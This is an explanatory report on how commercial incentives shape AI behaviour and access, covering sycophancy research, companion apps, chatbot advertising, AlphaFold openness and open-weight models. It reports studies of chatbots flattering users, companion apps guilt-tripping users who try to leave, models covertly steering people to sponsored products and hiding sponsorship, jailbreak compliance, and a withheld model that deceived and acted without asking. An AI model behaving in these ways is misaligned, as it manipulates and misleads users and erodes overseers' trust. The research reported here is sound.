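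El and Zou's experiment is also better evidence about sellers who use AI than about the laboratories that build it. They could retrain the models because Alibaba and Meta had published the weights. If a charity published the weights of its own models, sellers could retrain those too.

### Advice that takes the user's side

AI companies have to please the people who use their chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models flatter users and how the flattery affects users. One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

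In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. The hidden instructions, published in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

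On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted the approving version more, rated its answers 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. One of these experiments also varied whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement just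 as much.

A developer that trains on users' ratings, or counts return visits as success, therefore has a reason to build the version that gives worse advice. The strength of that reason is less clear. Nobody in the experiments talked to a neutral model, so part of the preference may be a dislike of being scolded by a machine. In the live conversations, nobody could know who had been at fault, and a model instructed to condemn everyone must sometimes have been the one giving bad advice. Participants said they would come back, but the researchers didn't check whether they did.

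### Flattery without a sale

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew suggested that training on users' approval causes flattery, as many researchers already believed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this idea on three small models whose makers had published copies saved after each stage of training. One was OLMo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute. After pre-training, these models learn to imitate example answers, then go through preference training, in which they learn from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

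Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Models trained only to imitate examples scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreeing with users' opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in a final training stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

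A nonprofit also produced a model that flatters its users. Commercial influence may still have reached it indirectly, because much of the example text in these training recipes came from frontier models that had been through preference training.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) attribute more of models' sycophancy to what developers do after pre-training. They tested 13 saved copies from five families of models. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after pre-training alone, but present in every copy with further training. Yang and colleagues did find this tendency after pre-training alone, though models at that stage often produce garbled text that is hard to score.

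Whose approval a developer uses also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. Overall, the answers people preferred were only slightly more agreeable than the ones they rejected, but the collections differed much more when a user had made a mistaken moral claim. In those cases, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers, by 23.4 percentage points. In a collection that sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, it lost slightly more often than it won.

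Any developer could reduce flattery by choosing its raters more carefully, but a company might find it harder to give up personalisation. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, 14 models wrongly agreed with the user 7 percentage points more often. Remembering users makes a chatbot more convenient and harder to leave, which matters less to a laboratory with no customers.

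### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot, and most of them earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye included a tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt, neediness or a hint of something left to tell. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never used these tactics.

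Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, is designed for mental health, and at the time had no advertisements and sold no premium extras. The comparison can't separate these possible causes, so it doesn't show whether legal form matters. Sources of income don't neatly explain the differences among the other five either, since Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate, while Replika carried none and had a rate more than twice as high. An outside audit also can't show whether a company wanted these replies or its model had learned them from fiction.

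To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even when it described grabbing them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

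Customers might quit an app over this. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the grab, and 43 after the hint of one more thing. The risk of losing customers would therefore tend to discourage companies from using the grab, the crudest tactic, but not the hint, the most effective one.

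### Advertising inside the answer

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a chatbot can sell. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a Kindle book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Most participants didn't know that the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books afterwards, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

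| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

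Compared with search, listing sponsored books first in a chat had no clear effect on how often people chose them, but instructing the model to persuade people nearly tripled the rate. Labels and an advance warning lowered the rate by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

According to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), when OpenAI announced its first advertising test in January 2026, it said it would label advertisements clearly and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that placement alone steers few people. But a company could make its chatbot promote products by adding a few lines to the hidden instructions, and most users wouldn't notice. Only 22% of the people whose chatbot openly pushed unlabeled sponsored books reported any bias.

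The participants lost little. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others, and people who had been persuaded were no more willing to swap their book for a dollar. But real advertisers choose what to promote, and they may need promotion most when their product is worse or costs more.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants, with instructions that suggested but didn't require favouring certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the models recommended it more than half the time, and on average they did so more often for users who seemed well off. Individual rates included 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

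Companies built all of these models, so commercial developers evidently have a lot of freedom to decide how far their models put users first. But no company did well on every test. In another test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time to disclose that its recommendation was sponsored. Newer models have replaced these and may behave differently.

Users can protect themselves, but only if they suspect they need to and know how. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment on twelve models. The most effective short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two from OpenAI.

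### Which customers reward accuracy

These experiments vary the instructions or training a model receives. None compares a model built by a charity with one built by a company. A fair test would need two developers with similar budgets, data and methods but different owners, and no such pair exists at the frontier. A charity that wanted popularity or donations could also train for approval, and a company can choose not to run ads.

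The studies also deal almost entirely with consumers, while most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and developers. If businesses pay more for a model that gets their figures right, a company that sells mainly to them has a commercial reason to reduce flattery. This is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

However, many business customers are sellers themselves. A booking site like the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment may want its model to sell travellers the more expensive ticket. A developer with only business customers might not need to flatter the public itself, but it could still earn money by helping its customers do so.

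## Who gets to use the technology

Companies say that their products put AI in the hands of ordinary people. Even a chatbot that flatters its users or shows them advertisements may be very useful to someone who would otherwise have none. Supporters of research bodies reply that real access includes the freedom to study the technology and build on it. The companies' claim can be checked against usage figures, and the best test of the reply is AlphaFold, the protein tool that DeepMind first gave away and later restricted.

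### A billion users who mostly pay nothing

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by late 2026, up from 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI counts just over 100 million paying customers, including business accounts, so about eleven in twelve users pay nothing. Google says its Gemini app has a billion monthly users, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. These monthly counts include people who used the product only once that month, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's weekly count.

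The free version of ChatGPT is not much worse than the paid one for everyday questions. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, while subscribers got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Luna made 62% fewer factual errors than an older model and Sol made 68% fewer. The gap between Luna and Sol is probably wider for long tasks that need a lot of computing.

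OpenAI says that advertising "helps support free and low-cost access", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October 2026 the ads ran in 89 countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Pakistan, and only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI matches ads to the conversation, so someone who asks about marathon meals might see one for grocery delivery, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February over the risk that the company would start pursuing engagement as social media companies do.

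So far ads cover only a little of the cost of serving free users, and subscribers, businesses and investors pay the rest. In August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar for each free user. OpenAI spent $7.5 billion providing its products in 2025, when ChatGPT had perhaps 600 million weekly users on average, or about $12.50 per user. Free users cost less than that because business customers use the models more heavily, but they almost certainly cost more than a dollar each.

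Companies accept this cost partly because free users bring in paying ones. As an opinion article in The New Republic points out, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its registration statement, meaning that people who like Claude then push for it at work. Free access offered for this reason lasts only as long as it helps to win customers.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. The cost of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. The newest models still cost more than that, but cheaper ones soon come close to them in ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra at a fifth of the price, TVN24 reports. Competition for customers explains some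 of this fall, but better chips, published research and free downloadable models also contributed.

### What people would want to be paid to give it up

When most users pay nothing, sales figures leave out most of what AI is worth to them. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In a 2025 article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got $97 billion in consumer surplus from AI in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main sellers. In a set of slides, Collis calculates the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months.

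Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is Generative AI Worth?* where a figure like $98 comes from. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, chosen at random from $1 to $500. A single answer reveals little about that person, but the share of people who refuse each sum traces a demand curve. The median user's value is the sum that half would refuse, and the average is the area under the curve. Subscribers who give up AI also save their fees, so their answers already account for what they pay.

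| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Value to the middle user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the yearly total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

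The average is almost eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. Some would no doubt hold out for more, but the choices were hypothetical, and others might have accepted a real offer of $500.

Collis concluded that consumers received $97 billion of the $104 billion in gains in 2024, or about 93%. This counts all of the companies' revenue as gains to them. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, so its investors were paying for part of what consumers enjoyed, and they expect to get their money back.

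These figures are good evidence that people benefit from AI, but weak evidence that companies should sell it. The question was about losing every AI tool at once, and a charity that ran an equally good chatbot for free would create the same surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests most people care little about who supplies the answers. The estimate also leaves out harms such as addiction and lost skills. It could even count addiction as a benefit, since someone who can't stop talking to a manipulative companion app might well refuse $500 to give it up.

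### Who is left out

Microsoft estimates how many people use AI in each country from anonymised data on its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 147 economies and found a strong link between AI use and national income. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, according to EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The share was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore. Microsoft (2026) ranked the United States, home of the leading companies, only 21st in the first quarter, at 31.3%.

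Those 18.8% come to about a billion people, fewer than OpenAI now counts for ChatGPT alone. OpenAI's figure is a few months newer, includes other age groups and may count people with several accounts more than once. Microsoft also leaves out some newer services and expects China's rate in particular to rise once it adds them, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. The estimates are least certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

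Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. The figures for electricity, internet and skills come from THD's *L'IA se répand très vite*.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI, second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% |
| Used AI, second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% |
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Have internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
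| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |

Microsoft describes the gap in use between the North and the South as widening, and it has grown from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6. But the ratio between the two has hardly changed since late 2025, because use grew by about 17% in the North and 15% in the South.

Much of the gap in AI use between the North and the South comes from unequal internet access rather than from anything AI developers do. Among people with internet access, about 32% in the North and 25% in the South use AI. If the South had the North's internet access and its new internet users used AI at the same rate as its current ones, the gap would shrink from 12.6 percentage points to about 6.6. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to use AI, and neither a company nor a charity can reach them just by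 building a better model.

Developers have more influence over how well their models work in different languages. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text online, use less AI than their income and internet access would predict. On a test of general knowledge in fourteen languages, the average gap between models' scores in those languages and in English has fallen from about 10 points to less than 1 since 2024. This helps speakers of Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but the test doesn't cover Lao or Chichewa, Malawi's most common language.

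A company has little commercial reason to fix this, since advertisers won't pay much to reach people with little money. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that poorer countries adapt cheap, narrow models to their own languages and needs instead of building frontier models. Downloadable models suit this approach because local developers can retrain them without asking permission.

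### AlphaFold, free and then restricted

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2021 DeepMind and a European public institute opened a free database of its predictions. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries.

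DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights, at first only for non-commercial use and later on more open terms. It withheld the training code and some of the processed data. Mohammed AlQuraishi, now at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold, a project that rebuilt the missing parts with four million hours of donated computing time (Understanding AI, *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*).

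The terms changed with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, and DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was already using it to look for new medicines. The journal Nature published the paper without the code. Outside scientists got a website for non-commercial work, which allowed ten predictions a day and couldn't handle new drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for Nature, repeatedly asked for the code but never received it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024).

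More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that AlphaFold 3 was published without its code, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. Nature's editor mentioned biosecurity as a possible reason for withholding the code, but a writer in Undark found that DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason. DeepMind's head of AI science said the company had to balance scientists' access against its parent company's wish to develop drugs through Isomorphic. In November 2024, DeepMind published the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights, according to Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

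By then outsiders were catching up. In the same month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which MIT Jameel Clinic's *Boltz-1* describes as a match for AlphaFold 3. OpenFold finished its own version a year later with help from drug companies that didn't want to depend on Google. It gave those companies early access and a say in the research, and released the model, code and data to everyone else. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, one structural biologist says some copies have "gotten close, but not super precise" because only the original developers know many of the small settings.

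| Tool | Developer | Released | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | 2021 | Anyone, after a change of licence |
| AlphaFold 3 | DeepMind and Isomorphic | May 2024 | Non-commercial users, with weights for academics on request |
| Boltz-1 | MIT researchers | November 2024 | Anyone |
| OpenFold3 | A consortium led from Columbia | October 2025 | Anyone |
| IsoDDE | Isomorphic | February 2026 | Isomorphic, including for work with its partners |
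| ESMFold2 | Biohub | May 2026 | Anyone |

Isomorphic, which has drug deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, has kept its newer system, IsoDDE, entirely to itself. It published 27 pages of results but almost nothing about the method. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," AlQuraishi said in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

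Three months later Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2 with its code and 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub says the model beats AlphaFold 3, but it didn't compare the model directly with some strong open rivals (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

Google's companies shared less as their drug business grew, as critics of commercial AI would predict. Biohub, a philanthropic institute with nothing to sell, then shared more than they did. But DeepMind, a company's laboratory, made the breakthrough in protein folding before universities, which had started decades earlier and had far more people working on it. Biohub's sharing also depends on money Zuckerberg made from advertising.

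The restrictions reduced access without ending it. By November 2025 the AlphaFold 3 website had made more than 8 million predictions for "thousands" of researchers, while the free database of finished predictions had 3 million users. Reading a prediction is easier than making one, so the restrictions explain only part of that difference.

Outsiders finished a first open rebuild in just six months because DeepMind had described its algorithms in the paper and these models cost millions of dollars to train. A frontier language model costs billions, and its developer publishes much less about it. OpenFold's source of funding is the part of this story most likely to carry over to language models. Companies that buy AI have a selfish reason to fund an open alternative, and Konwinski's research commons could ask them for money first.

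Open projects also face commercial pressure. In January 2026, Boltz's developers founded a public benefit corporation so they could take venture capital, according to Scaling Biotech's *Open source protein models*. By June, the company was selling access to new drug-design tools (Buntz, 2026, *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*).

### American firms and Chinese downloads

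The best general-purpose models that can be downloaded for free are Chinese, and American businesses use them widely. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to whichever model a customer chooses. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of its American traffic, according to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. The committees warn that the OpenRouter data may "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because firms can also run them on their own machines. The data could also overstate their use, since people who use a switching service are the most likely to compare models.

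Firms use Chinese open-weight models mostly because they are cheaper. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token, though that is the extreme case, and a weaker model may need more tokens to finish the same job. Firms also want control. Airbnb, which uses a model from Alibaba in customer support, told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, was able to retrain a model from Moonshot AI and sell the result as its own because it had the weights.

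The committees have several security objections. When the inquiry began, they worried about American firms sharing data with Chinese AI companies (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). This is a danger for firms that use a Chinese company's online service, but firms that run downloaded weights on their own computers need not send anything to China. Moolenaar also fears hidden vulnerabilities. Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy" because its main point is that tests might miss a problem, which is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

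The worry about dependence is more convincing. A firm can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but they would quickly become outdated if the Chinese developer stopped releasing new ones. Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. By then Cursor belonged to SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models, so security may not have been its only reason.

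Garbarino and Moolenaar want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to American frontier models for training. The initiative is close to Konwinski's commons, though the lawmakers aim to compete with China.

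### How much danger open weights add

Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but criminals can also misuse closed models, as in the spying campaign that used Claude. The right measure of the risk from open weights is therefore the harm they make possible beyond what closed models already allow.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous they could become by training one further on biology and hacking. The resulting model was less capable in both fields than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold, and at most slightly better at biology than the open models people could already download. OpenAI had an interest in this finding because it wanted to release gpt-oss, but trying to build the most dangerous version is a much tougher test than checking the normal one.

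A month later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined a model from DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This gap is better evidence about DeepSeek's training than about open weights, because the trick didn't require anyone to alter the model.

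These tests suggest that open weights added little danger in 2025, mainly because the open models were not the most capable. But if open models stay about three months behind as models improve, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available without safeguards about three months later. That delay gives companies time to repair software flaws, but it helps much less against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in three months.

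### Models and findings that stay inside

Some systems never reach the public. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual conference. The model too often departed from its instructions, tended to deceive, and took risky steps without asking the user, according to TVN24's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Few people would have wanted OpenAI to release it. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because others might misuse it, and Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE secret to make money. Outsiders cannot reliably tell these motives apart and usually have to accept the company's explanation.

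In a larger case, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5, 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Two companies and one government therefore decided who would learn of the problem first. Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, since publishing an attack before people can replace the affected systems would be reckless. Withholding the names does more harm, because a foreign bank can't check whether it relies on one of the algorithms.

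Customers played no part in the companies' decision not to publish, because the models were not on sale. The companies gave up a scientific triumph, at least for now, and a laboratory without products would have faced the same choice.

### Would a laboratory without customers share more?

Non-commercial laboratories vary widely in how much they release. Biohub and the Allen Institute publish almost everything they make, while national laboratories that work on weapons publish very little. Safe Superintelligence, a company that also has no customers, has not released a model. A laboratory that sells nothing has no trade secrets to protect from competitors, but it also doesn't earn money by letting outsiders use its work, which is a company's strongest reason to do so.

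A public body that sells nothing may still keep a technology from the public. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it. Companies helped spread it, and online banking and shopping came to depend on it.

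A public developer would therefore need a legal duty to provide access. The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for such developers, counts an AI system as public only if it is available to everyone, free or at cost. At OpenAI's 2025 cost per user, serving 1.2 billion people would take about $15 billion a year, more than seven times CERN's budget. A group of rich countries could afford that, and could start with speakers of the languages that advertisers neglect. But the duty would need an exception for dangerous abilities, and the governments funding the developer would probably decide when to use it. If a public laboratory had made the December discovery, it would very likely have told its own government first, as the companies did.
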